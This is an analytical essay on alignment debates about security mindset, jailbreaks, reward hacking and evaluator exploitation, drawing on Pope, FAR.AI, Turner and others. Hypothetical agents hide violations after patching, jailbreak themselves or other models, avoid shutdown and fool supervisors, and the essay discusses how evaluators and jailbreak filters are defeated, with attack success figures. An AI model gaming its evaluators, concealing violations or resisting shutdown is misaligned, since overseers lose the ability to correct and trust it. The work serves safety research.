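Yudkowsky has long wanted alignment researchers to think more like computer security experts. His dialogue for the research institute MIRI, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), borrows the term "security mindset" from the security expert Bruce Schneier. One character divides the mindset into an easier half, called ordinary paranoia, and a much harder half. She warns that people with only the easier half can overestimate how safe they are.

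In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope (2023) took this to mean that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to how hard alignment will be and which research is worth doing, and saw no reason to believe it. Pope argued that machine learning has odd properties that security lacks. For example, swapping neighbouring layers of a language model barely hurts its performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense and may open a security hole. Larger models also tend to be more robust. In security, people can check whether they have broken something, but alignment researchers mostly can't. Pope gave jailbreaks as an example, because some people treated them as proof that the standard training method had failed, while others, including Pope, did not.

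Pope's main argument, though, was that computer security has an adversary who looks for any flaw and exploits it, while training usually doesn't. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block about 0%, because attackers adapt to it. But an alignment technique that produces an AI with human-compatible values 99% of the time stays at 99%, because using it once does not make gradient descent (the algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score) change in ways that defeat it. Pope thought such a technique would be very close to a full solution, and that developers could close most of the remaining gap by training several models and having them check one another, or by searching for inputs on which the models disagree.

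If a filter stops 99% of jailbreak attempts and an attacker makes 300 independent attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one gets through. The attacker can then reuse and share it, and soon the filter stops very little of what attackers send.

Pope accepted that deployed models face this kind of pressure from some users, who adversarially optimize their inputs. ChatGPT kept the vast majority of ordinary conversations on track but quickly failed against a clever prompter. However, it did not itself systematically steer normal conversations towards contexts in which it would break OpenAI's rules. When Pope asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 about jailbreaks, their answers favoured avoiding them, which Pope described as a weak "meta-preference", a preference about keeping one's own values intact.

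Pope also argued that alignment can't require perfect robustness, because people don't have it. Enough pain, starvation or exhaustion would make any person act badly, however moral, and we don't conclude that all humans are misaligned. On this view, alignment depends on whether a person or an AI moves towards or away from the inputs that would break its values. People try hard to avoid torture, and an AI that knew it was vulnerable and had the right meta-preferences would also take steps to protect itself. Pope expected such an AI to be far easier to build than one that no input could defeat.

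Pope raised the difficulty that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. He answered that an AI that might exist one day cannot sabotage earlier work to prevent it, so researchers should aim to avoid creating hostile systems. Some researchers think gradient descent could produce a hidden planner inside a model, which would then manipulate its own training. Pope rejected this for several reasons, including that such a planner would have few ways to influence training.

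### Two things that 99% could measure

Pope's comparison depends on what the 99% is a percentage of. If it is the share of finished models that turn out well, it already includes the effects of training, so training won't lower it later. But developers can't easily measure that share. They can more easily measure how often an evaluator judges a sample of replies correctly, and training can lower that accuracy even without an adversary.

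Suppose that, before training, an evaluator correctly judges 999 of every 1,000 replies from a policy. The other reply uses a trick that the evaluator overrates, and each round of training makes the trick 1.5 times as likely relative to everything else. About half of the replies use the trick after 17 rounds, and 99.9% do after 34. The evaluator is then wrong about almost every reply, although nobody set out to defeat it and gradient descent never changed.

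These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of decline, known as overoptimization, and Wolf and colleagues reduced it in their tests by retraining the evaluator. Training can also strengthen only behaviour that the policy already shows at least occasionally, so if the policy never tries the trick, training never rewards it. Pope is therefore right that training is less able than a person to find an evaluator's errors, but an imperfect evaluator can still become less accurate as training continues.

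In a related objection, a commenter on Pope's essay wrote that security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back", and that the point of artificial intelligence is to put intelligence inside the system. Pope replied that the principles governing training do not think back, but that a misaligned AI would, and security mindset would then be appropriate. Pope added that the real research question is how to build an AI that doesn't game its specifications, and that large pretrained models had already brought enormous progress on that question because they generalise better from limited examples in the way their developers intend.

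The commenter agreed that training isn't trying to trick anyone. But training still searches for a program that scores well on whatever objective and data the developers choose, and the commenter thought most choices would lead to a misaligned system. Choosing well would therefore take a security mindset, even if the search itself is neutral. The two now agreed about where the pressure comes from but disagreed about how many of the available objectives lead to misaligned systems. Jailbreaks provide little evidence about that disagreement.

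### An agent that gains by getting round its constraints

Pope observed that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself, but ChatGPT answered one message at a time. Another commenter asked what would happen if a language model acted as an agent with a lasting goal. Its training would rule out some effective ways to reach the goal, so a way around the training would be useful for almost any goal. The commenter found the chatbots' stated preference against jailbreaks interesting but not very convincing, because nothing had yet given them a reason to act against it. An agent's behaviour would depend on whether that preference or its goal had more influence.

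The same commenter expected patching to make things worse in one respect. If developers notice agents jailbreaking themselves and train the behaviour away, they also select for agents that hide it. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an agent tends towards 100 kinds of violation, 90 open and 10 hidden, and that each round of patching removes 90% of the open kinds and 30% of the hidden ones. After two rounds, about 1 open and 5 hidden kinds remain. Patching has removed 94% of the problem, but the hidden share has risen from 10% to about 84%. A developer who counts only visible violations would think that 99% of the problem had gone.

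In this example, patching only removes things, but it would do more harm if training also taught the agent new ways to hide. The argument also applies only if the agent's goal conflicts with its constraints in practice. An agent with a lasting goal might still decline to look for errors in its own evaluation.

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), a response to a later essay that Pope wrote with the researcher Nora Belrose, argues that ChatGPT's good behaviour in 2023 should have given people very little comfort. It draws an analogy to squirrels, which nobody expects to invent birth control, so their failure to do so is almost no evidence of what they would do if they were much smarter. Pope replied in the comments that evolution and machine learning work too differently for one to predict the other. Pope also said the essay argued that developers will reach an aligned AI before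 one that could destroy civilization, because human values are easy for a model to learn and act on.

Pope may well be right about evolution, but the objection doesn't depend on the squirrels. If a system can't carry out a plan, we can't test whether it would carry out a bad one. People can run that test on agents that act without supervision and have loopholes they could exploit, but jailbreaking a chatbot is not a substitute for it.

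### Are jailbreaks a way of controlling AI?

Belrose and Pope's essay *AI is easy to control* claimed that "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method", and so make no sense as evidence that AIs are hard to control. In Pope's explanation, a developer trains a model to behave in one way, then some users write prompts to make it behave in another, and the model typically follows whichever technique someone applied last. On this view, the model is under control throughout, though different people control it at different times. Pope compared this to ping-pong, where a spectator would be wrong to conclude that balls have an inner tendency to reverse direction.

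The alignment researcher Sam Marks disagreed in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). The developer wanted a model that would never say racist things, whatever its input, but a little adversarial pressure was enough to make the model say them. Marks concluded that the developer had failed at alignment, while the attacker had succeeded. Marks suggested that this happens partly because models keep tendencies from their first stage of training, such as continuing a text the way a plausible web page would. Removing the unwanted tendencies is part of the developer's job.

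The commenter Noosphere89 defended the essay, arguing that humans still control the model because a human has to carry out the jailbreak. Someone else agreed that people should separate misuse from misalignment because they need different solutions, but described two ways an AI could be the jailbreaker. A policy could find outputs that its own reward model wrongly scores highly, or an agent could jailbreak other models that stood between it and its goal.

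Both sides have a point, because they mean control by different people. A jailbreak is good evidence that text can steer a model and that the developer can't stop others from steering it. It isn't evidence that the model has aims of its own. But a tendency to follow the latest text would matter a great deal in an evaluator, because its input includes the work it judges, which the policy writes. The feature that Belrose and Pope found reassuring in a chatbot would then give the policy some control over its own score.

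Marks had a similar worry about training. If the reward favours replies that look good to evaluators over replies that are good, it doesn't help much that human values are easy to learn. Training can only select for tricking an evaluator once the model can do it well, so the problem could appear suddenly as models improve.

Byrnes focused on other parts of the essay. He argued that even if controlling AI has an easy technical solution, people may not use it, and some will deliberately build systems that pursue an outcome very hard. He also thought the essay's evidence applied only to AI trained in roughly the way that language models were. A more brain-like system would keep learning while it worked, so the results of an experiment on it would be open to question as soon as it learned something new. Belrose disagreed, saying that the arguments didn't require AI to resemble a language model,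 only that developers could adjust its internals directly, and that experiments could include the ongoing learning. In a system that never stops training, it would also be harder to distinguish training pressure from the system's own pursuit of a goal.

### When the policy exploits its evaluator

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, located the danger in the training setup. Its *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that most plans for aligning an AI use a second machine-learning system, usually an evaluator, to train or check the first. If the first system can exploit the evaluator, the plan fails. FAR.AI expected evaluators to be exploitable because, as far as it knew, no machine-learning system that did anything non-trivial had ever withstood a well-resourced attack.

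For each training scheme, FAR.AI then asked whether the policy could exploit the other system and whether it would have an incentive to. It called the resulting ratings subjective.

| Training scheme | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
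| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Ability depends on resources and information. A policy might have only the computation it uses to produce an answer, or a large computing cluster. It might have rough information about what kinds of test exist, the ability to query the evaluator, or a full copy of the evaluator's code and weights. Incentive is highest when the evaluator's output is what training maximizes. This is why reinforcement learning on a reward model gets a high rating and, in FAR.AI's view, why reward hacking is so common. Human corrections during training help, but the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people too.

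Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone. It should make people harder to trick, but FAR.AI pointed out that it doesn't protect against output that fools both the people and their AI assistants. Imitation is safer because training only pushes the policy to match a set of examples. The nearest thing to reward hacking is copying those examples too closely, which does little harm. But imitation stops at about human level.

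Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal to overcome that limit. Developers take a model that imitates people, let it ask copies of itself parts of a hard question, and train a new model on the results. The model has a reason to avoid questions that would make its copies fail, so FAR.AI rated its incentive to ask them as low. But the model has very good information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could cause errors throughout the tree of questions.

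FAR.AI attributed the medium incentive for auditing tools to optimization pressure from developers, since a tool that only inspects a model gives it no reward. If developers abandon training runs that fail an audit, or adjust the settings until a run passes, they are selecting for models that pass. A model that knew about the audit and had long-term aims might try to fool even a single final check, although it would have only partial knowledge and no chance to practise.

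The ratings do not assume a clever policy. FAR.AI remarked that in practice the adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as gradient descent. This is where FAR.AI most clearly disagrees with Pope, who counted the absence of a scheming intelligence as the absence of an adversary. The example of the trick that spreads through a policy's replies supports FAR.AI, because selection alone was enough to defeat the evaluator. But FAR.AI's table supports Pope by showing that the risk depends heavily on the scheme, and that developers can choose arrangements in which training gains little by fooling anything.

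An attacker supplies the incentive, so a successful attack on an evaluator is evidence about ability. It shows that an exploit exists and roughly how much effort it takes to find. It doesn't show whether training, or the policy's own goals, would push toward that exploit. An attack on the policy is even weaker evidence about reward hacking, because reward hacking has to fool the evaluator rather than the policy.

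FAR.AI was therefore less worried about attacks on the main system. An aligned but exploitable system need not be dangerous, especially if it can improve itself and repair the weakness. Pope's comparison with humans under torture supports a similar conclusion. Neither argument addresses misuse, though a well-meaning system could still do great damage if someone talked it into helping with a weapon. FAR.AI also considered a world in which even superintelligent systems remain exploitable. It called that situation volatile and thought it might end in systems constantly exploiting one another, a standoff, or an agreement not to attack.

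### A Go program with a blind spot

FAR.AI's main evidence that making AI systems more capable may not remove their exploitable weaknesses came from Go. In 2022 its researchers and their colleagues attacked KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. They trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. The same exploit worked on two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. A DeepMind team working at the same time found ways to beat its own replica of AlphaZero.

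The researchers chose Go because they expected Go programs to be hard to attack. Withstanding an opponent is a Go program's whole purpose, but only one of a chatbot's many aims. KataGo also looks ahead before it moves, which should help it avoid traps. Looking further ahead made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

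FAR.AI acknowledged that results in Go might not carry over to other settings, and that more general systems might be more robust. In early 2023, it guessed that developers had a 20% chance of solving the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards and a 35% chance of never solving it. The Go result still shows that a system can be superhuman on average and lose almost every game to an opponent that has trained against it.

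The experiment also makes it harder to distinguish an outside attacker from a training process. People decided to attack KataGo, but reinforcement learning found the winning strategy by rewarding the adversary for victories, much as it rewards a chat policy for high scores from a reward model. The adversary could in principle have won by becoming the better all-round player, but exploiting a blind spot was easier. A chat policy can likewise raise its score by giving better replies or by fooling its evaluator, and which is easier will depend on the difficulty of the task and how prone the evaluator is to mistakes.

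## Deciding whether an agent would search for errors in its own evaluation

The training process that beat KataGo had no plan, but an agent that plans its own actions could deliberately look for flaws in its evaluator. Whether it would do so depends on what it is trying to achieve. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that two common designs for such an agent would make it search for these flaws (*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, 2022, on Turner's website, TurnTrout).

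### Wanting diamonds or wanting a high rating

In the example, developers want an AI to make as many diamonds as possible. The AI's policy proposes plans, and an evaluator predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The developers build a good enough evaluator, then train the policy to look for plans that the evaluator rates highly.

Suppose the second part succeeds completely, so that the policy chooses plans only by their ratings. A plan that would produce many diamonds gets a high rating, but so does a plan that would produce none and causes the evaluator to greatly overrate it. If the evaluator's worst mistakes produce higher ratings than any honest plan could get, a policy that searches well enough will choose a plan that exploits one of them. The policy is then searching for adversarial inputs to its own evaluator because its training worked as intended.

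Such an agent is evaluation-seeking, while a value-directed agent wants the diamonds themselves. Both may rate their plans before acting. Turner and Baker give the example of someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. That person is only using an evaluation, but would be evaluation-seeking if their sole aim in life were to find the plan they would rate as most fun.

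Turner returned to the argument later in 2022 in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, on TurnTrout, because many readers had misunderstood it. Training an agent with an evaluator doesn't necessarily make it seek high evaluations. If developers reward an agent whenever it touches a diamond, the rewards change how it makes decisions, and it may end up wanting diamonds, rewards or something else. The robot arm that hovered in front of the camera fooled its evaluator, but it probably had no aim concerning the evaluator. The argument also doesn't require the agent to tamper with any equipment. For example, it could seek plans that Albert Einstein would have rated highly, even though he is dead.

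### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner and Baker illustrate the difference with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well (they call this son value-child) or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well (evaluation-child).

At first the boys behave alike. Evaluation-child chooses plans using the scores his mental model of his mother gives them. As he understands her better, the model comes to include her crush on the gym teacher, which unconsciously raises her opinion of any plan that involves being near the gym. He starts working a little less and spending more time there. Once he is much smarter, he discovers that if he writes certain meaningless symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

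Value-child rejects any plan that he predicts will involve slacking off. Doing so doesn't lead him to study his mother's weaknesses. As he gets smarter, he thinks about how his values might change and tries to prevent those changes, because a lazier future self would do less work.

Turner's follow-up describes value-child's first day at school in more detail. His friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts he will still be thinking about it in maths class if he stays, so he makes an excuse about a homework problem and walks away. His thinking produced a good plan for working hard, but he never searched for a plan that he would rate highly.

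The parable assumes that the mother can create value-child but doesn't explain how. Turner and Baker accept that a superintelligent value-child might go wrong for other reasons. They argue only that he would have no reason to run one particular search.

### Taking the maximum over all plans

The other design they criticize is an agent that considers every possible plan, predicts the results, scores them with a fixed formula and carries out the plan with the highest score. Researchers call this argmax. The agent doesn't have to care about ratings as such, but its search will include plans that score highly only because of errors in the formula.

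A person comparing a few options can usually consider one more without harm, because they can ignore it if it turns out to be worse. The risk is greater for an agent that searches a very large number of plans. Suppose an agent has five possible actions at each of 30 steps, which gives it about 9 × 10^20 plans. Suppose also that its evaluator is accurate except that it overrates one plan in a billion, scoring each of these above every accurately rated plan. It would then overrate more than 900 billion plans, and an agent that chose the highest-rated plan of all would be certain to choose one of them. An agent that considered only ten plans would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of considering one, provided that its way of generating plans didn't favour them.

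Better evaluators don't obviously solve this. Turner and Baker considered three, and expected a wide enough search to defeat each of them.

| How the agent scores a plan | Plan that could get a falsely high score |
|---|---|
| People with greatly enhanced abilities think about it for 5,000 years and write down how many diamonds it will produce | A series of actions that impairs their thinking and makes them write down a huge number |
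| A formula counts the diamonds that a model predicts will exist in 100 years | One that makes diamonds exist briefly on the right date, or exploits an error in the model |
| A learned, human-like concept of diamonds responds to the predicted result | One that produces objects which trigger the concept more strongly than diamonds do |

Developers could tell the agent to reject suspicious plans, but they would have to identify every suspicious plan correctly, which amounts to getting the formula right in the first place. Simple goals such as planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses don't help either. An agent that could only choose squares would avoid the nearest-unblocked problem in noughts and crosses, but this agent chooses among real-world plans, including ones that affect whoever judges the game. Turner and Baker took this as a sign that the trouble comes from the design rather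 than the complexity of human values.

They also rejected the idea of improving the evaluator as the policy improves. The common assumption that judging a plan is easier than producing one may not hold if the producer knows how you judge and writes plans to mislead you. In the follow-up, Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent policy, and about 90% confident that nobody would do so even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter than the policy.

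Turner and Baker's reply to another proposal, quantilizing, is weaker. A quantilizing agent chooses at random from the best few per cent of some ordinary range of plans, which limits how hard it selects for errors. They asked what range and cut-off developers should use, and doubted that any cut-off would work well if the range were all plans, weighted equally. They didn't show that no suitable range exists.

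Turner later conceded that maximizing is safe in some cases. For example, an evaluator could give a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exactly specified way, and 0 to everything else. The agent couldn't fool this evaluator, but it would also do only what somebody had already written down. The problem should also be mild for agents with very few possible actions. But developers mostly want AI to find plans that they couldn't find themselves, and Turner knew of no safe way to find such plans by maximizing.

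### The non-adversarial principle

Both designs break a rule that Yudkowsky had proposed for advanced AI. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that an AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators. If an AI has an off-switch, its designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. If they don't want the AI to use the internet, they should build one that wouldn't use it even with access. They may still keep the AI disconnected as a fallback, just as engineers put a containment shell around a nuclear reactor without planning for the core to melt.

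The reasoning is that everything a computer does follows from what its designers set running. If they run a search for ways to escape and rely on it finding nothing, they have to anticipate every route it might find. The entry suggests that an AI might produce mobile phone signals by carefully timing its use of memory, but says the real danger would be a route nobody had thought of. Even if the search fails, running it wastes computing power, much like putting a tiny refrigerator in a toaster to cool the bread as it heats.

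A companion entry, Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, treats measures that oppose the AI as extra safeguards. It recommends that designers first direct the AI towards the right action or keep it from thinking about an unsafe area at all.

Turner applies the same rule to the parts of a single agent. In the evaluation-seeking design, developers build a policy that tries to trick the evaluator, then try to build an evaluator that the policy can't trick. An agent that maximizes over all plans has a similar problem with itself. It has to consider the most effective manipulations that anyone could aim at it without overrating any of them. Turner thinks it would be wiser for the agent never to consider them.

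On this view, a successful attack on an evaluator shows that a fallback is weak. This matters because even a well-designed reactor needs a sound containment shell. But the attack doesn't show whether the agent's design would put the fallback to use.

Arbital calls implementing this principle a major open problem. An agent that wants to fetch coffee can't do so after someone switches it off, so if it is clever enough, its search for ways to fetch coffee will include ways to avoid being switched off. Designers could make it want a shutdown button to exist, but it might then want nobody to press the button. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want it pressed, it has a reason to influence what people want.

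This limits what we can conclude from Turner's argument. An agent that wants diamonds has no reason to distort its own estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce, but it may still have a good reason to fool a human supervisor or another AI system that could stop it from making diamonds.

### Must safety properties withstand an attack?

Soon after ChatGPT's release, a forum user called DragonGod asked why the safety of a powerful AI system should have to be adversarially robust, meaning that it holds up even when something is searching for ways to break it. DragonGod accepted that ChatGPT needed this because some users were trying to break it, but didn't see who the attacker would be for a powerful AI. If it was the AI itself, DragonGod thought, the designers had already made a serious mistake.

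One commenter answered that the attacker would be the agent's own planner, and illustrated this with a fairly standard reinforcement learning design. A value network estimates how good a situation is, a world model predicts the results of actions, and an action network suggests actions to try. A tree search uses all three to explore possible futures and picks the action that leads to the highest estimate. If the value network can't distinguish diamonds from "liemonds", fakes that are much easier to make, the search will favour liemonds because it can get far more of them. The agent isn't being hostile and, by its own standards, hasn't made a mistake.

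Another participant gave an example of this from tabletop role-playing games. Players discover that, under the game master's homemade rules, they can mix bread, garlic and a basic healing potion to cause an enormous explosion. This ruins the battles the game master had planned, although the players are not the game master's enemies and have followed the rules.

A defender of Turner's view replied that the planner is a tool that the rest of the agent uses. An agent that wants diamonds would use its planner to find ways to get diamonds, and would have no reason to use it to maximize the output of its value network. Training rewarded the agent for getting real diamonds, so it learned steps such as studying geology or visiting jewellers. Making liemonds takes different steps, which training never encouraged.

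The defender compared this with a program that scores how much an image looks like a face. If you search all possible images, the highest-scoring one may be a strange pattern that the program wrongly rates as a face. But the defender was willing to bet that if you took 10,000 images from a model trained to generate faces and kept the five with the highest scores, those five would still be faces. On this account, an imperfect evaluator poses little danger if the agent's plans come from a source that usually produces sensible ones.

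The commenter who wanted robustness thought this underestimated a clever agent. People learned to value saving lives when the only lives they could save were those of people in ordinary human bodies. Someone with that value might still decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer could simulate their minds later. Evolution never rewarded this, but people can easily think of it because they can reason about things in general. An agent that is good at finding ways to get diamonds might think of liemonds just as easily.

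Both agreed that the tree-search agent optimizes its value network. They disagreed about whether capable agents in general will work that way, and neither had evidence from such agents. The case for robustness is therefore strongest for a design that explicitly searches for whatever a learned estimate rates highest, and weaker for an agent that mostly follows learned ways of solving problems. The commenter exempted language models because they had no planner and so needed protection only from their users. That argument applies less well to a language model that works through a long task as an agent and compares plans along the way.

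### Whether competition favours agents that maximize

If maximizing works better than the alternatives, developers may use it even if it is dangerous. One commenter told Turner that an AI that doesn't maximize would lose a fair economic contest to one that does. Turner thought the opposite was true, because an agent that considers every plan spends effort imagining manipulations and more effort resisting them, while an agent that can decide what to think about next would avoid both.

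The commenter from the robustness debate replied that any real agent has to ignore most possible plans, but that it would be very lucky if the plans it ignored to save time were also the ones it would wrongly rate highly. The commenter added that a better model of the world should help the agent find harmful exploits as well as good plans.

Paul Christiano objected on more practical grounds. He argued that planning against a score is effective, and that people may well build it into powerful systems or systems may learn it themselves. He knew of no equally powerful safe substitute, so he thought someone has to make planning safe unless it turns out not to be useful or people can agree not to use it. Turner replied that agents can keep planning as long as developers don't make high ratings the aim.

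Competition rewards planning, but it can't reward considering every plan, because no real agent can do that. The realistic danger is gradual. Developers have good commercial reasons to let an agent compare more plans and to score them with a learned estimate that is quick to compute. The further they go in that direction, the more the estimate's errors influence what the agent does.

### A learned value also has errors

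Value-child's idea of hard work has to exist somewhere in his brain, and an AI's idea of diamonds would exist in a neural network with its own adversarial inputs. The last row of the table is an example of this. In the follow-up, the commenter tailcalled imagined that value-child reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and dies after asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that value-child could make such a mistake. But value-child isn't looking for plans that mislead him, and an intelligent agent that knows it can be misled will usually try to avoid such plans.

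Turner's third essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, holds that an agent's values "steer optimization; they are not optimized against", so the values don't have to work in every possible situation. The version on TurnTrout describes a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday home. If he knows this while he is elsewhere, he will avoid the house and try to change. But Turner also accepted that one value can lead an agent to misapply another. A buyer's desire for luxury might lead him to see buying a golden laptop as a way to stimulate the economy, so that it appeals to his altruism.

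Steven Byrnes objected that Turner had hidden the conflict without removing it. The agent pursues diamonds as it understands them, which may differ from what the developer has in mind. Where the two ideas differ, the agent will think it has found a clever way to make diamonds, while the developer will see it exploiting a loophole.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked why training would produce value-child instead of "almost-value-child", who values doing hard things and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Developers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward an agent for making them. Even an agent that learned the right concept would have to decide how many impurities a diamond can contain. If impurities make production slightly cheaper, an agent running many factories has a strong reason to test how much impurity its concept of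 a diamond allows, even though it has no wish to fool itself.

Turner replied that a value-directed agent can behave well with somewhat imperfect values, but an evaluation-seeking agent can be ruined by finding a single plan that its evaluator badly overrates. Shah agreed that values don't have to be perfect, but thought seriously wrong values would be just as disastrous. He also thought an evaluator could be reliable enough that a particular agent couldn't exploit its errors. A supporter of Turner argued that training can instil the wrong thing under either design, and that evaluation-seeking adds a second problem. Shah answered that the size of the problems matters more than the number.

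Turner and Baker's argument is a strong reason not to make high ratings an agent's final aim, but a much weaker reason to expect a value-directed agent to be safe, because it doesn't show how developers would instil the right value and check that they had succeeded. Turner's later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading unnecessary, but that is true only if developers have another reliable way to instil the right value and check for it.

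### Questions to ask about a particular agent

Three questions remain from the debate for anyone who has found a flaw in an evaluator and wants to know whether an agent would look for it. One is about what the agent wants, and the other two are about what it could find. This matches the distinction between incentive and ability that FAR.AI drew in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*.

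**Is the agent pursuing the evaluator's output?** Turner describes two versions of a man called Bill. One finds his workshop broken into and his diamonds gone, and quickly thinks through what to do. The other wants only to believe that he has diamonds, and studies neuroscience to get better at deluding himself. Both judge their own plans, but only the second would take a pill that made him falsely believe he was rich in diamonds. Developers can give an agent a similar choice between doing the task and taking an option that plainly doesn't do it but scores higher. Researchers have run tests of this general kind on trained models, though an agent that suspects a test may hide its preference.

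**How wide is its search over plans?** The width of an agent's search depends on how the plans were selected as well as how many the agent compares. Shah pointed out that comparing two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because something had to select those plans from all the others. An agent that picks the best of 10,000 fairly ordinary plans may be less likely to find a strange exploit than one that compares ten plans that an earlier search selected for high scores.

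**Can it model the evaluator?** Evaluation-child could exploit his mother only as far as he could predict her judgement. An agent might learn to predict its evaluator by reasoning about it or querying it many times, but training can also teach the agent about the evaluator's errors without such reasoning. In an example from the robustness debate, a value network slightly overrates blue diamonds, and training against it makes the policy favour blue. If the policy later finds a bucket of blue paint, it may start painting diamonds. An outside attacker who discovered this error would have found a weakness the policy had already learned to use.

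## Comparing what each search can change and what feedback it gets

In the blue-diamond example, an attacker and a training process would arrive at the same error. How often that happens depends on what each can change and what feedback it gets from each attempt. The table compares the three sources of optimization pressure on these two points and three related ones.

| | Outside attacker | Training process | Agent at work |
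|---|---|---|---|
| What it varies | Prompts and other text that the target reads | The policy's answers, code and actions | Its own actions, plans and notes |
| Feedback | Refusals and replies, sometimes scores or gradients | A reward for each attempt | Test results, error messages, people's reactions |
| What keeps it near normal text | Nothing, unless the attacker wants readable prompts | The starting model's habits, often with a penalty for drifting from them | Habits from training |
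| Number of tries | From one to millions | Often tens of thousands or more | Usually few per task, but many copies may be working |
| Knowledge of the target | From none to a full copy | None, although rewards gradually shape the policy around the evaluator's errors | Whatever it has read or can find out |

### What follows from each difference

Attacking an evaluator by altering a reply changes the same thing that training changes, whereas a jailbreak changes text that a chat model doesn't write during training. For any attack result, it helps to check where the altered text appears and whether the policy ever writes there.

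A search can improve faster when its feedback shows partial progress. A lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations. Someone who learns only whether the lock opened may have to try them all, but someone who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 30 tries. An attacker who gets a flat refusal learns only that the attempt failed, while a numerical score is more like feeling the clicks because it can show whether an attempt came closer.

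*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks that differ in how they use feedback. The template attack uses none and picks one of eight ready-made disguises at random each time. In the rewriting attack, a second language model revises the prompt using the target's last reply and a verdict on it. The third attack is GCG, the token-swapping search that Kwa and colleagues used. It needs a copy of the target because it uses gradients, which show roughly how changing each token would affect the reply. One step of GCG tests 128 candidate strings, so Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the attacks by computation instead of number of tries. Against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GCG needed about 17 times as much computation as the templates to reach a 50% success rate.

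Reinforcement learning normally gets one score for a whole reply and no gradients from the evaluator. It may therefore be unable to find a weakness that a gradient-based search found, but testing this requires running both searches on the same reward model.

Attackers don't have to write sensible text, but those who want to will find it harder to make an attack work. On *ContextBench*, a benchmark for methods that edit text to bring out a chosen behaviour, the leading methods struggled to be both effective and fluent. Training starts from a model that already writes normal text, and it can reward only what that model tries. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of lessons from reinforcement learning, training mostly made a model more reliable at things it could already do. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, but the share of problems it solved at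 least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

A drift penalty keeps training even closer to normal text if it measures drift from the original model. In the formula that Xie and colleagues used, training multiplies a reply's probability by exp(r/λ), before rescaling. If developers repeat the training and use the latest model as the reference each time, the factor after K rounds is exp(Kr/λ). With λ = 1, when one reply scores one point more than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of 2.7 in one round and about 22,000 in ten. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which concerns a type of model mostly used to generate images, warns that repeated updates without a tie to the original model encourage reward hacking. An attack that uses strange text is therefore more relevant to training when the tie to the original model is loose.

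The number of tries a search needs gives a rough idea of how common a weakness is. With no more than ten queries per request, the templates succeeded on at least 94% of requests to each of the three Qwen2.5 models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested. Successful prompts must therefore be common among disguises of that type, so another search that tries similar text would probably find some. But a string that took a thousand rounds of gradient search to find could be the only one that works among many similar strings.

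A limit on queries doesn't necessarily limit the attacker, who can practise on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized suffixes against a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the suffixes then worked on 15% of requests to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. An attack developed without any access to its target is stronger evidence about what an agent could do to an evaluator it has never seen. Results from an attack that needed a full copy of the target apply mainly to agents that could get one.

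### Strange strings, gaps in training and misplaced trust

Adversarial inputs also differ in what they exploit. In *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, Pfau distinguishes cognition attacks from generalization attacks. A cognition attack combines the model's generally useful circuits in a way that makes them malfunction. Pfau's examples include GCG's suffixes and requests in base-64, which encodes text as letters and digits. A generalization attack exploits a question that training left open. For instance, ordinary examples of helpful answers don't determine what a model should do when a user asks for bomb instructions and says that someone will kill them if they don't get a bomb.

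Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) reach a similar view of meaningless suffixes in *The Persona Selection Model*. They describe a chatbot as a character, the Assistant, that a language model has learned to play. They think gibberish at the end of a request exploits "bugs" in the network that spoil its portrayal of the character, much as getting an author drunk could change a character in a story. They doubt that the gibberish leads the model to consider the Assistant more willing to help with a crime.

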